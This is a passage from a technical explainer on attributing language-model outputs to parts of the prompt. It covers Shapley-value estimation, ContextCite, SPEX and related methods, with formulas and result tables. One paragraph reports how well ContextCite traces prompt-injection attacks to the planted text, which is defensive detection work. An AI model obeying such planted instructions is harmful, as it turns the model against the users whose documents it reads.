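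Because passages in this model never attend to each other, most of the table of comparisons between tokens is empty. TextGenSHAP uses *block-sparse attention*, which skips the empty blocks, and FlashAttention, whose memory use grows in proportion to the prompt length instead of its square. Together, these methods let one GPU process up to 20,000 tokens.

Enouen and colleagues tested accuracy indirectly. They used the document scores to reorder search results for questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and measured how early the relevant passages appeared. The area under the recall curve rose from 84.2 to 86.0 with 3 permutations, 87.5 with 10 and 88.5 with 100. A few permutations may therefore be enough to find useful documents, though this doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Attention weights, which need no masked prompts, reached 88.4. On MIRACL, a second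 set of search questions, the Shapley ranking lowered the area from 80.2 to 77.3. They attribute the drop to the dataset, which has relevance labels for only about ten passages per question. When they added labels generated by a model, the Shapley ranking did improve the result.

### Can today's models reuse passages separately?

The language models in TextGenSHAP all belong to the T5 family, which has separate encoders and decoders. Most current large language models have only a decoder, which reads the entire prompt as one sequence, so they don't allow the exact reuse that made fusion-in-decoder so fast.

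Suppose passage 1 says that a bridge opened in 1932 and passage 2 says that it closed for repairs six years later. When a decoder-only model processes passage 2 after passage 1, the keys and values it caches for "six years later" may contain information about 1932. If software then hides passage 1 but reuses the cache for passage 2, the model may still be able to give the opening year, in which case Shapley attribution would give passage 1 too little credit and passage 2 too much.

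Processing each passage alone prevents this leak, but then no passage can draw on an earlier one. The model would process "it closed for repairs" without the earlier text that identifies "it". Scores computed from the joined caches would therefore describe a model that reads each passage separately.

Recent work on serving language models offers a compromise. Wu and colleagues describe several systems that reuse the cache of a block of text even when different text comes before it, and then recompute the tokens that the change is likely to affect most. They differ in how they choose those tokens:

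- **CacheBlend** compares the old and new keys and values in the first layer and recomputes the 15% of tokens that changed most.
- **EPIC** recomputes a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of each block.
- **CacheCraft** recomputes the tokens that paid most attention to text outside the block.

CachePrune extends the CacheCraft approach to blocks of any length above a minimum, such as 128 tokens. It reuses a stretch of text only if its tokens attend more to one another than to what came before, and in one configuration it recomputes 25% of the tokens. Wu and colleagues built it to let different users share cached text without revealing private details, not to explain models. They report that it shortens the wait for the first token by up to 4.5 times compared with no sharing, with a negligible change in answer quality.

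For attribution, the saving wouldn't depend on where two prompts first differ. If a system could store every passage once and recompute 15% of the tokens for each coalition, it would save about 85% of the token processing, even with uniform random masks, where an ordinary cache saves almost nothing. Single sentences would be harder to handle this way, since most are much shorter than CachePrune's suggested minimum length.

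But an attribution method needs more precision than a chatbot does. The quality tests for CachePrune compare the words in the model's answers with reference answers written by people. An error of 0.1 in the log-probability of a response would rarely change the answer, but in a prompt with 4,000 sentences, it could easily exceed the true scores of most sentences. Sampling more permutations wouldn't necessarily remove the error, because reusing the same cached passage can bias the value in the same direction each time.

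A block that the system cached while reading the full prompt may carry information from passages that a coalition is supposed to exclude, and recomputing 15% of its tokens may not remove all of it. Caching each passage separately would be safer. Before relying on either version, a user could run a few hundred masked prompts with and without block reuse and compare the marginal contributions, which would take little computation compared with a full set of permutations.

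## Can far fewer masked prompts suffice if only a few sources matter?

Most long prompts contain far more text than the model uses for any one statement. If only one of 4,000 sentences affects an answer, leave-one-out scoring takes 4,001 calls to find it. Random masks can find it with far fewer. Each mask removes about half the sentences, and the answer becomes less likely whenever the important one is missing. An irrelevant sentence has a 1 in 2 chance of fitting any one mask's result. After 12 masks, about one irrelevant sentence will still fit every result by chance. After 20, the chance that any does is below 1%.

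Real prompts usually have several important sentences with effects of different sizes, so elimination isn't enough. A regression can use the same masks to estimate all the effects together.

### A regression that prefers zeros

Suppose a program runs m masked prompts. Let y(j) be the value for mask j, and let z(i, j) be 1 if mask j keeps sentence i and 0 if it removes it. A linear surrogate predicts y(j) as a constant b plus the coefficients w(i) of the sentences that remain. With 4,000 sentences and 32 masks, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the results perfectly, so ordinary least squares can't choose between them. The *LASSO*, a method that the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1990s, chooses the b and w that minimise

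(1/(2m)) × Σ over j of [ y(j) − b − Σ over i of w(i) × z(i, j) ]² + λ × Σ over i of |w(i)|.

The first part measures how badly the surrogate predicts the model. The second part penalizes the total size of the coefficients, so a sentence gets a nonzero coefficient only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty. If the program ran every possible mask once, the penalty would move each coefficient toward zero by 4λ and set any coefficient smaller than that to zero. With λ = 0.01, a coefficient of 3 would become 2.96 and one of 0.03 would become 0.

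Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a statistical result for masks that keep each source independently with probability 1/2. The number of masks needed is proportional to k × log n, where k is the number of sources that matter and n is the total number of sources. Going from 98 sentences to 4,000 raises the logarithm from 4.6 to 8.3, so a prompt with about 40 times as many sentences needs less than twice as many masks if k stays the same. The result assumes that the sources' effects add up, and it doesn't specify the constant of proportionality.

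### ContextCite

ContextCite applies the LASSO to language models in four steps:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Draw random masks that keep each sentence with probability 1/2, and delete the rest.
3. For each masked prompt, measure the probability p of the original statement and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), called the *logit*.
4. Fit the LASSO with λ = 0.01 and use the coefficients as scores.

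The conversion in step 3 helps because a linear function can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. For a long response, p is tiny and the logit is almost the same as the log-probability. They differ for nearly certain statements, where raising p from 0.9 to 0.999 adds only 0.1 to the log-probability but 4.7 to the logit.

To test whether only a few sentences matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. The number was often small, even in long contexts. But this count misses duplicated facts, as leave-one-out scores do, so the true number may be higher.

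In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 masks. Two sentences mattered, and the logits fell into four clusters depending on which of the two were present. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a linear surrogate suits this case well.

Across question answering and summarisation, ContextCite with 32 masks matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out on both the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score. Using up to 256 masks improved the results further. How many calls it saves over leave-one-out depends on the length of the text. With 32 masks, it needed about a fifth as many calls on the Wikipedia articles, which averaged 166 sentences, but saved none on the news articles, which averaged 32. The tests only used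 prompts that fit within about 8,000 tokens, so they did not measure the method's accuracy on much longer ones.

With Claude Opus 5.5, a single permutation pass over the 100,000-token prompt priced earlier would cost $800. If 32 masks were enough, the cost would fall to $6.40, and 256 masks would cost about $51. The masked calls can all run in parallel.

Attribution to individual words is harder. On a set of reading questions, the word-level surrogates had lower linear datamodeling scores than the sentence-level surrogates had on other datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a statement may depend on many words, which makes the coefficients less sparse, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

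ContextCite also did well at finding planted instructions, which usually have a single strong source. It ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama 3 8B. On Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-generated ones. In one apparent error, Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal not to the planted text but to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. However, the model also refused when the planted text was removed.

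### What the coefficients measure

ContextCite's coefficients estimate the Banzhaf values of the logit, not its Shapley values, and the penalty pulls these estimates toward zero. An unpenalised fit that weights all masks equally gives Banzhaf values, a result that *Explaining by Removing* (2020) credits to Hammer and Holzman (1992). *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) builds an estimator on this kind of regression and reports that it is more accurate than random sampling on eight datasets.

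The difference from Shapley values is largest when a prompt repeats information. Suppose several sentences give the same year, and keeping at least one of them raises the logit by 6. The fourth column of the table assumes that the program runs every mask, and the last column gives the probability that a sample of 32 masks includes one that removes all the copies.

| Copies | Shapley value, each | Banzhaf value, each | LASSO score, each | Chance of a mask without the year |
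|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.96 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.375 | 0.335 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0 | 3% |

If the prompt contains ten copies of the year, the random masks will probably never remove all of them at once, so the program can't detect that the year matters. The reverse problem arises if an answer needs five sentences together, because only one random mask in 32 keeps all five. Adding interaction terms lets the surrogate represent such cases but gives it more coefficients to fit.

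Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem with duplicates and suggest holding back a few masks to test the surrogate's predictions. This test is worth doing because it takes few extra model calls, but a few random masks would miss the ten-copy problem for the same reason the original sample did.

The ContextCite paper also compares its method with KernelSHAP, using LASSO for both so that only the weighting of the masks differs. Removing ContextCite's top sentences lowered the response's log-probability more than removing KernelSHAP's, especially when both methods used few masks. One likely reason is that KernelSHAP uses many of its masks on coalitions that keep or remove just one sentence. With 98 sentences, its sampling weights put about a fifth of the masks on these coalitions, and most of those masks test a sentence that doesn't matter. The comparison shows that uniform masks are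 better for finding influential sentences when only a few masks are used. It doesn't show which method comes closer to the exact Shapley values, and the LASSO penalty moves KernelSHAP's scores away from those values too.

### Later tests by other researchers

When Wang and colleagues planted five copies of an instruction in long stories, ContextCite was much faster than Shapley sampling with 20 permutations but less precise. Redundancy probably explains part of the difference in precision. Only about 16 of 500 random masks would remove all five copies, and each copy has little effect in the other masks.

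In the comparison by Trinh and colleagues, the ranking is less clear. Their score is the geometric mean of two accuracy fractions, one for keeping only the top passages and one for removing them. On cybersecurity questions with Llama 3 8B, TracLLM scored highest for the single top passage, with 0.61 against 0.38 for ContextCite, 0.31 for AttriBoT and 0.16 for TokenShapley. For the top three passages, ContextCite was slightly ahead of TracLLM, 0.56 to 0.53. Each prompt had only six passages, so 64 calls would have covered every coalition, and the test can't show whether sparsity saves calls on long prompts.

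Keeping the earlier part of the response fixed can also make attribution miss the sources of statements that follow from it. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the second sentence may get no sources. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces chains of sources backwards, one step at a time, in conversations between users and AI agents. One version uses ContextCite with 64 masks per step, and masks text by blocking attention to it instead of deleting it. The paper reports that the step-by-step search recovers chains of sources with ContextCite's scores as well as with attention scores, on all four models tested.

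### Explaining a closed model with an open one

ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed response, which providers of closed models often withhold. Picov and Goru (2026) get around this in *RoPE-LIME* by having GPT-4o mini write the answer once and using Qwen-8B, an open model, to measure how likely that answer is under each masked prompt.

RoPE-LIME fits a linear surrogate by weighted least squares, without the LASSO penalty. It gives more weight to masked prompts that are closer to the original, measuring closeness from the distances between the tokens' internal representations in the open model. The regression predicts how much the open model's probabilities change, regardless of direction. RoPE-LIME then takes the coefficients' absolute values and rescales them to sum to 1, so a user can't tell whether a sentence supported the answer or worked against it.

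Picov and Goru say that the number of masks grows logarithmically with the number of features. Their formula is c × log K, but in the best setting for each prompt length, c was either the number of sentences or half of it. In those settings, the number of masks therefore grows slightly faster than the number of sentences, so the results don't show the kind of saving that ContextCite aims for.

The main test used HotpotQA sentences that people had marked as evidence. The table gives the probability that a marked sentence scores higher than an unmarked one, where guessing gives 0.5.

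| Sentences per prompt | Prompts | RoPE-LIME | With leave-one-out masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

RoPE-LIME did better at every length, but Picov and Goru chose its best setting for each row on the same prompts, which inflates its results. The prompts were also very short.

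The open model's scores also agreed better with human labels of influential words on 50 general-knowledge questions (0.56) than did those of gSMILE (0.43), an earlier method that queries the closed model again for each masked prompt. Picov and Goru conclude that good attribution on short questions doesn't strictly require the closed model. But agreement with human labels can't establish that, because GPT-4o mini may have relied on words other than the labelled ones.

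The score directly measures how much each sentence helps *Qwen* predict GPT-4o mini's words. As with AttriBoT's proxy models, the score will be too high for a sentence whose content only the larger model learned in training. Using a proxy from the same family helped AttriBoT, but this is rarely possible with a closed model.

A user can still use the open model's scores to pick candidate sentences. Deleting the top few and asking the closed model again takes only a few calls, and a changed answer is much better evidence that those sentences matter than their scores are. Picov and Goru don't report such a test.

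### A guarantee for leave-one-out scores

The statistical result behind ContextCite does not apply if sources interact strongly. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that allows for interactions, but only for leave-one-out scores. Its algorithm uses the model's derivatives instead of random masks.

The method first makes removal gradual by giving each player i a weight w(i) between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed). In every attention step, it multiplies the player's share of attention by 1 − w(i) and rescales the shares so that they still add up to 1. A weight of 1 has the same effect as deleting the player without changing the other tokens' position numbers.

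The response's log-probability is then a smooth function of the weights, and a Taylor series can approximate the value after removing player i:

value without i = v(N) + T(i) + T(i, i) + T(i, i, i) + …

Here T(i) is the slope as the player begins to fade, and the later terms correct for curvature. A single backward pass through the model, the same calculation developers use in training, gives T(i) for every player. The later terms are harder to compute. For 4,000 sentences, the second-order coefficients form a table of 16 million numbers, but the series uses only the 4,000 on the diagonal.

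To avoid computing the whole table, the algorithm draws a random complex number g(j) for each player. One derivative calculation then gives the sum over j of T(i, j) × g(j) for every i. Multiplying player i's sum by the complex conjugate of g(i) gives T(i, i) on average, because the products with other players' random numbers cancel. Using complex numbers makes the same cancellation work for higher orders. Liaw and colleagues call each such calculation a *sketch*. They run several, discard the most extreme results and combine the rest.

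The estimate is noisy for a player that interacts strongly with others, so the algorithm estimates the noise for each player, removes the noisiest players one at a time to get their exact scores, and uses the sketches for the rest.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called *stability*. For each order r, take all the coefficients of that order, square them, add them up and take the square root. Stability requires the result to be at most

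α(B) / B^r for every B > 0,

where α(B) is a bound that depends on the model and the prompt. The proof uses B = 4. If α(4) = 1, the limit is 1/4 for the slopes, 1/16 for the second order and 1/64 for the third. Since each limit covers the whole prompt, only a few players can have large effects or strong interactions. This is a looser form of sparsity, because the other coefficients can be small instead of zero.

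Under this assumption, the number of calls needed to estimate every leave-one-out score to within ε × α(4), with 99% probability, is proportional to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε.

The number of players doesn't appear in the formula. But the error depends on α(4), so the algorithm is as accurate on a long prompt as on a short one only if α(4) stays about the same as the prompt grows.

The constants are also large. With the settings used in the proof, an ε of 1/16 takes about 19,500 calls. For the 4,000-sentence prompt, the algorithm would fall back on removing each sentence in turn. With 100,000 tokens as players, it would need about a fifth as many calls as exact leave-one-out. Proofs usually use conservative settings, so fewer calls may be enough in practice.

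Liaw and colleagues also prove that any method that learns about the model only through such calls can do better by at most a constant factor. The proof uses functions in which all the effects are second-order. Finding the leave-one-out scores then means finding the diagonal of a matrix by multiplying it by chosen vectors, and too few multiplications leave at least one entry uncertain. The limit doesn't apply to methods that examine the model's internal calculations or make a stronger assumption, such as most effects being exactly zero.

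Each call takes more compute than an ordinary one because it has to run the model backwards as well as forwards, and track several orders of derivatives in complex arithmetic. Commercial interfaces don't offer this, so the algorithm is only practical for models with public weights.

The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B and a prompt with 12 short paragraphs, only one of which answered the question. Liaw and colleagues computed that paragraph's score exactly, kept it in the prompt, and sketched the other 11 with eight sketches per trial. Over 128 trials, the estimated size of the coefficients fell with each order up to the fourth, as stability requires. The sketches also varied less than those from an older technique that doesn't use backward passes. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that removing all 12 paragraphs one by one may be faster. Because the prompt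 had a fixed length, the test can't show whether α(4) grows with the number of players, which matters most for long prompts.

The result doesn't extend to Shapley values, which also depend on prompts with most of the text missing. The Taylor series starts from the full prompt. Removing one sentence is a step of length 1, while removing 2,000 of 4,000 sentences is a step of length √2,000, or about 45. For the longer step, the proof's bound on the error from cutting the series short would involve α(179) instead of α(4). For the second-order functions in the lower-bound proof, α(179) is about 2,000 times as large. Even a perfect version of the algorithm would fail on duplicated facts, as leave-one-out does.

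## Can sparse Fourier methods recover interactions and Shapley values?

ContextCite's surrogate gives each sentence one coefficient, so it can't represent an answer that needs two sentences together. Adding coefficients for groups of sentences would fix this, but 100 sentences form about 79 million groups of up to five, and the LASSO would have to fit a coefficient for each. Sparse Fourier methods assume that only a few hundred groups matter, and try to find them without checking the rest.

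### The Fourier transform of a value function

Any value function on n players can be written as a weighted sum of 2^n simple functions, one for each set T of players. The function for T equals +1 if a coalition contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. So

v(S) = Σ over all T of F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|,

where |S ∩ T| is the number of players that belong to both S and T. The weight F(T) is the *Fourier coefficient* of T:

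F(T) = (1/2^n) × Σ over all S of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × v(S).

Suppose an answer needs both sentence A and sentence B. Then v is the logical function AND, which is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Only one of the four coalitions has a nonzero value, so every coefficient is either 1/4 or −1/4. The table compares this game with two other games for two players.

| Set T | Needs both (AND) | Either one suffices (OR) | "Never fails" |
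|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| A | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| B | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| A and B | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 |

The last column simplifies an example from Kang and colleagues, the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Removing either "never" or "fails" turns the praise into criticism, but removing both leaves praise. The value is therefore 1 with both words or neither, and 0 with only one.

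We can check the AND column by multiplying each coefficient by its sign for a coalition and adding the results. For the full coalition, the signs for A and B are negative and the sign for the pair is positive, so the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. For A alone, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.

The coefficient for a pair of sentences is positive when the two are useful only together and negative when they duplicate each other. Shapley values don't show this difference.

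One could also build v from AND functions, which are easier to interpret, but Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier version because it is less sensitive to noise. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all coalitions, so small errors in the values tend to cancel. The AND coefficient for a group of five adds and subtracts 32 values without dividing, so the errors accumulate. Once the Fourier coefficients are known, they are easy to convert into AND terms.

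### From Fourier coefficients to Shapley values

Kang and colleagues derive the conversion with an integral, but the four axioms give it more quickly. By additivity, a player's Shapley value is the sum of its values under the separate functions, each multiplied by F(T). Take the function for one set T:

- A player outside T never changes it, so that player gets zero.
- All the members of T affect it in the same way, so they get equal shares.
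- The shares add up to the function's value for the full prompt minus its value for the empty one. This is (−1)^|T| − 1, which is −2 if T has an odd number of members and 0 if it has an even number.

Each member of an odd-sized set therefore gets −2/|T|, and members of even-sized sets get nothing. For the whole value function,

φ(i) = Σ over sets T of odd size that contain i of −2 × F(T) / |T|.

In the AND game, the only odd-sized set that contains A is {A}, so A gets −2 × (−1/4) = 1/2, and so does B. The OR game has the same coefficients for A and B, so their Shapley values are also 1/2. In the "never fails" game, both words have Shapley values of zero, even though removing either one reverses the meaning.

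The Banzhaf value is even simpler, at −2 × F({i}). It differs from the Shapley value only because of odd-sized sets of three or more. If an answer needs three sentences, the coefficient is −1/8 for each single sentence and for the triple. The Banzhaf value is then 1/4 and the Shapley value is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, as in the table of small games at the start.

Anyone who knows the large Fourier coefficients can compute Shapley values, Banzhaf values and interactions without further model calls, but finding those coefficients takes most of the computation.

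### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, uses masks that combine many coefficients into a few sums. It gives each player a random b-bit label and makes one masked prompt for each of the 2^b possible b-bit codes. A masked prompt keeps a player if the number of positions where the code and the player's label both have a 1 is odd.

Suppose the labels are 01 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C. The codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 then produce four masks: the empty prompt, A with C, B with C, and A with B. The label of a set of players is the digit-by-digit sum of its members' labels, with 1 + 1 = 0. Applying the Fourier formula to the four measured values gives one total for each label. If the answer needs both A and B, and C is irrelevant, the totals are as follows.

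| Label | Sets with this label | Total of their coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | the empty set; A, B and C | 1/4 |
| 01 | A; B and C | −1/4 |
| 10 | B; A and C | −1/4 |
| 11 | C; A and B | 1/4 |

Four calls give all four nonzero coefficients, but they don't show which set each one belongs to. The 1/4 in the last row could come from C or from the pair of A and B.

SPEX settles this with *shifts*. A shift flips a chosen group of players in every mask, adding those that were missing and removing those that were present. This reverses the sign of F(T) if the group contains an odd number of T's members. Flipping C turns the four masks into C alone, A alone, B alone and all three sentences. The total in the last row is still 1/4 after the flip, so it can't belong to C and must belong to A and B. (The eight masks used so far are all the masks that three players allow, so the method saves nothing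 here. With 100 players and b = 8, each of the 256 totals combines 2^92 coefficients.)

Flipping the players one at a time would take 100 shifts for 100 players. SPEX instead flips groups taken from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used to protect digital messages from noise. It then decodes the pattern of sign changes to find the members of T. This takes only about t × log2(n) shifts for n players, where t is the number of errors the code can correct. Decoding is guaranteed to work if the size of T plus the number of misread signs is at most t. Kang and colleagues set t to 5, so SPEX can identify a group of three even with two misread signs. When a measurement is close to zero and its sign is doubtful, the decoder also tries the opposite sign.

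Decoding usually fails if two large coefficients share a label. SPEX therefore repeats the design with C = 3 independent sets of labels, because coefficients that share a label in one design will probably have different labels in another. When SPEX decodes a coefficient, it subtracts it from the total for its label in each of the three designs. If another large coefficient is then the only large one left in a total, the decoder can usually read it. This process, called *message passing*, continues until SPEX can decode no more coefficients.

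The number of model calls is about

C × 2^b × t × log2(n).

For 100 players with C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, this is 3 × 256 × 5 × 6.64, or about 25,500. The actual number is 31,488 because BCH codes come in fixed sizes, and the next one up needs 40 shifts. Including the unshifted set, that makes 41 sets of 768 masks. SPEX chooses all the masks in advance, so the calls can run in parallel.

The formula grows only with the logarithm of n, but it also depends on b. The method needs enough totals to keep the large coefficients apart, so a value function with twice as many large coefficients needs about twice as many calls.

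### How well SPEX predicts the model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three text tasks. DistilBERT, a small classifier, judged whether movie reviews were positive, with words as the players. Llama 3.2 3B answered questions from HotpotQA, with sentences as the players. It also answered questions from DROP, which require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, with words as the players. The table shows R² on random masks for surrogates fitted with b = 8. The linear surrogate has one coefficient per player, and the pairwise one adds a coefficient for every pair.

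| Text | Players | SPEX | Linear | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | not run |
| Reviews | 512–1,013 words | 0.73 | 0.61 | not run |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | not run |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | not run |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
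| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not run |

SPEX beat the linear surrogate in every row, so interactions clearly matter. But most of its advantage on the shorter texts came from pairwise interactions, and on HotpotQA prompts of 32 to 63 sentences the pairwise surrogate did slightly better. SPEX's main benefit is that it can still search for interactions when there are too many pairs to list. KernelSHAP often scored below zero on the same test.

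The results for Llama are much weaker than those for DistilBERT. After about 30,000 calls per prompt, the surrogate still left a third to a half of the variation in Llama's output unexplained. Some of that variation may come from interactions that SPEX missed, and some may come from many tiny effects that no sparse surrogate could represent.

The reviews of about 1,000 words are also a less convincing test of scale than their length suggests. The standard version of DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so unless the reviews were split up, any words past that limit couldn't have affected its output. DROP is a better test, and SPEX's advantage over the linear surrogate shrank to 0.07 on its longest texts.

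On the HotpotQA prompts, SPEX found more of the human-marked evidence sentences than two methods that search all groups of up to three sentences, and it needed fewer masks. In one 128-sentence prompt, its strongest three-sentence interaction was among exactly the three marked sentences.

Kang and colleagues also tested SPEX on a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two appearances of the word "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both appearances of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model matched the prompt to the famous puzzle and gave its usual answer. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a single short prompt.

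For Llama 3.2 3B, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which says that the reader hasn't stretched yet. That sentence ought to help, because it gives another reason not to pull the lever. Deleting it, as a direct check on this part of the explanation, raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

### ProxySPEX: letting decision trees find the interactions

Tens of thousands of calls per explanation is too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by assuming that interactions are *hierarchical*, meaning that if a group of players has a large Fourier coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too.

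The AND and OR games are perfectly hierarchical, since the coefficients for A and B are as large as the one for the pair. The "never fails" game is not, because the pair has a large coefficient and the single words have none.

To measure how common hierarchy is, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on movie reviews and captioned images until its surrogate reached an R² of 0.9. They then took the largest coefficients and removed one player at a time from each group. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the largest coefficients. The models were DistilBERT and CLIP, which matches images with captions. Neither generates text, so the result may not hold for language models that do.

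ProxySPEX works in four steps:

1. Draw uniform random masks and run the model on each one.
2. Fit *gradient-boosted trees* to the results. A decision tree predicts the value by asking a series of questions about which players are present. Boosting adds up many trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.
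4. Fit the sizes of those coefficients again on the original data, if that improves the predictions.

Trees suit hierarchical functions because they are grown greedily, each time adding the split that most improves their predictions. In the AND game, splitting on whether A is present already helps, and when A is present, splitting on B determines the value. In the "never fails" game, splitting on only one of the words doesn't improve the predictions, so the greedy method has no basis for choosing either.

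The third step needs no model calls. A leaf of a tree predicts a constant, which is the coefficient of the empty set. At a question about player i, let L be the coefficients of the branch where i is absent and R those of the branch where i is present. The combined coefficients are

F(S) = (L(S) + R(S)) / 2 and F(S with i) = (L(S) − R(S)) / 2.

For the AND game, the branch where A is absent always predicts 0. The branch where A is present splits on B, so its coefficients are 1/2 for the empty set and −1/2 for B. Combining the branches gives 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for A, −1/4 for B and 1/4 for the pair, as before.

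Butler and colleagues gave each method between 2 and 8 times n × log2(n) masks, or about 1,330 to 5,320 model calls for 100 players. On reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth as many calls. It was only about 3 times faster for DistilBERT and 5 times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. With a larger language model, the calls would take up more of the total time, so the speedup should be closer to tenfold.

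Averaged over four datasets, ProxySPEX's surrogates were about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO surrogates fitted to the same masks. The advantage grew with the number of masks, because the LASSO surrogate stopped improving once it had learned the players' separate effects. ProxySPEX was also better at choosing which players to remove to change the output most. At these budgets, SPEX itself beat the LASSO on that test only for movie reviews.

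The tests on text generation used 50 prompts each from HotpotQA and DROP. (The paper's main text says that the models were Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but its appendix says Llama 3.2 3B.)

### Correcting the trees' errors

ProxySPEX computes exact Shapley values for its tree surrogate, not for the language model. Computing them more accurately won't correct errors in how the trees approximate the model. Two estimators from 2026 use trees to reduce the number of model calls, then correct the trees' errors.

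Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, present ProxySHAP, which splits the value function into the trees' prediction and the *residual*, the part they get wrong. By additivity,

score for v = score for the trees + score for the residual.

ProxySHAP calculates the first term exactly and estimates the second from the masks it has already run. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* introduced this correction for single players, and Thies and colleagues extended it to interactions. The residual is usually much smaller than the original values, so its estimate is less noisy.

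They also avoid the Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow as 4^d for a tree of depth d. Each leaf of a tree predicts some constant c for coalitions that contain r particular players and none of l others. For Shapley values, a required player gets

c × (r − 1)! × l! / (r + l)!

from that leaf, and a forbidden player gets −c × r! × (l − 1)! / (r + l)!. In the AND game, one leaf requires both sentences and predicts 1, so each gets 1! × 0! / 2! = 1/2. Adding up the leaves takes far less time than extracting Fourier coefficients from deep trees.

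The correction doesn't always improve the result. For single players, the bound on its variance scales with log(n)/m, where n is the number of players and m the number of calls. For interactions among k players, where k is at least 2, the bound scales with n^(k−1)/m, so the added noise can easily exceed the bias that the correction removes. Thies and colleagues recommend correcting interaction scores mainly when there are fewer than 30 players or when m is much larger than n^(k−1). With 4,000 sentences as players, the second condition requires far more than 4,000 calls for pairs and far more than 16 million for triples.

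In tests on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and captioned images, ProxySHAP had lower reported errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of KernelSHAP to interactions, at both small and large budgets. Some of the tables had over 1,000 features, but exact values for text required running every coalition, which limited those games to 25 players. ProxySHAP also did best on captioned images with about 60 to 72 players and between 1,000 and 100,000 calls, where the test was to add and remove players in order of importance. There, the correction took about ten times as long without improving the result.

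### An estimator that ignores even-sized groups

The second estimator uses the fact that even-sized groups contribute nothing to Shapley values. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, call it OddSHAP. It replaces each value with

v_odd(S) = (v(S) − v(everything except S)) / 2.

The odd part of a game keeps the coefficients of odd-sized sets and removes the others. The AND and OR games have the same odd part, which is 1/2 for the full prompt, −1/2 for the empty one and 0 for a single sentence, so they have the same Shapley values.

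The formula also explains Covert and Lee's finding that KernelSHAP is more accurate when each coalition is paired with its complement. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the pairing splits the regression into independent odd and even problems, so the even part of the model's behaviour no longer adds error to the Shapley values.

OddSHAP draws masks in complementary pairs, fits boosted trees to the results, and uses ProxySPEX to pick the odd-sized groups with the largest coefficients. It then discards the trees and fits a regression to the odd values, with one term for each player and one for each chosen group. The regression uses KernelSHAP's weights and forces the scores to add up to the whole effect. If OddSHAP ran every coalition, the scores would be the exact Shapley values whichever groups the trees had chosen. A poor choice of groups therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't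 prevent it from converging.

By default, the regression has one term for every ten calls. With fewer than ten calls per player, it can't include a term for every single player, so OddSHAP returns the trees' Shapley values instead.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested it on eight games with 14 to 101 players and up to 20,000 calls. The table shows the mean squared error for four of these games with about 100 calls per player. LeverageSHAP is an improved KernelSHAP, and RegressionMSR uses trees with the residual correction, much as ProxySHAP does for single players.

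| Model explained | Players | Calls | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT on reviews | 14 | 1,440 | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
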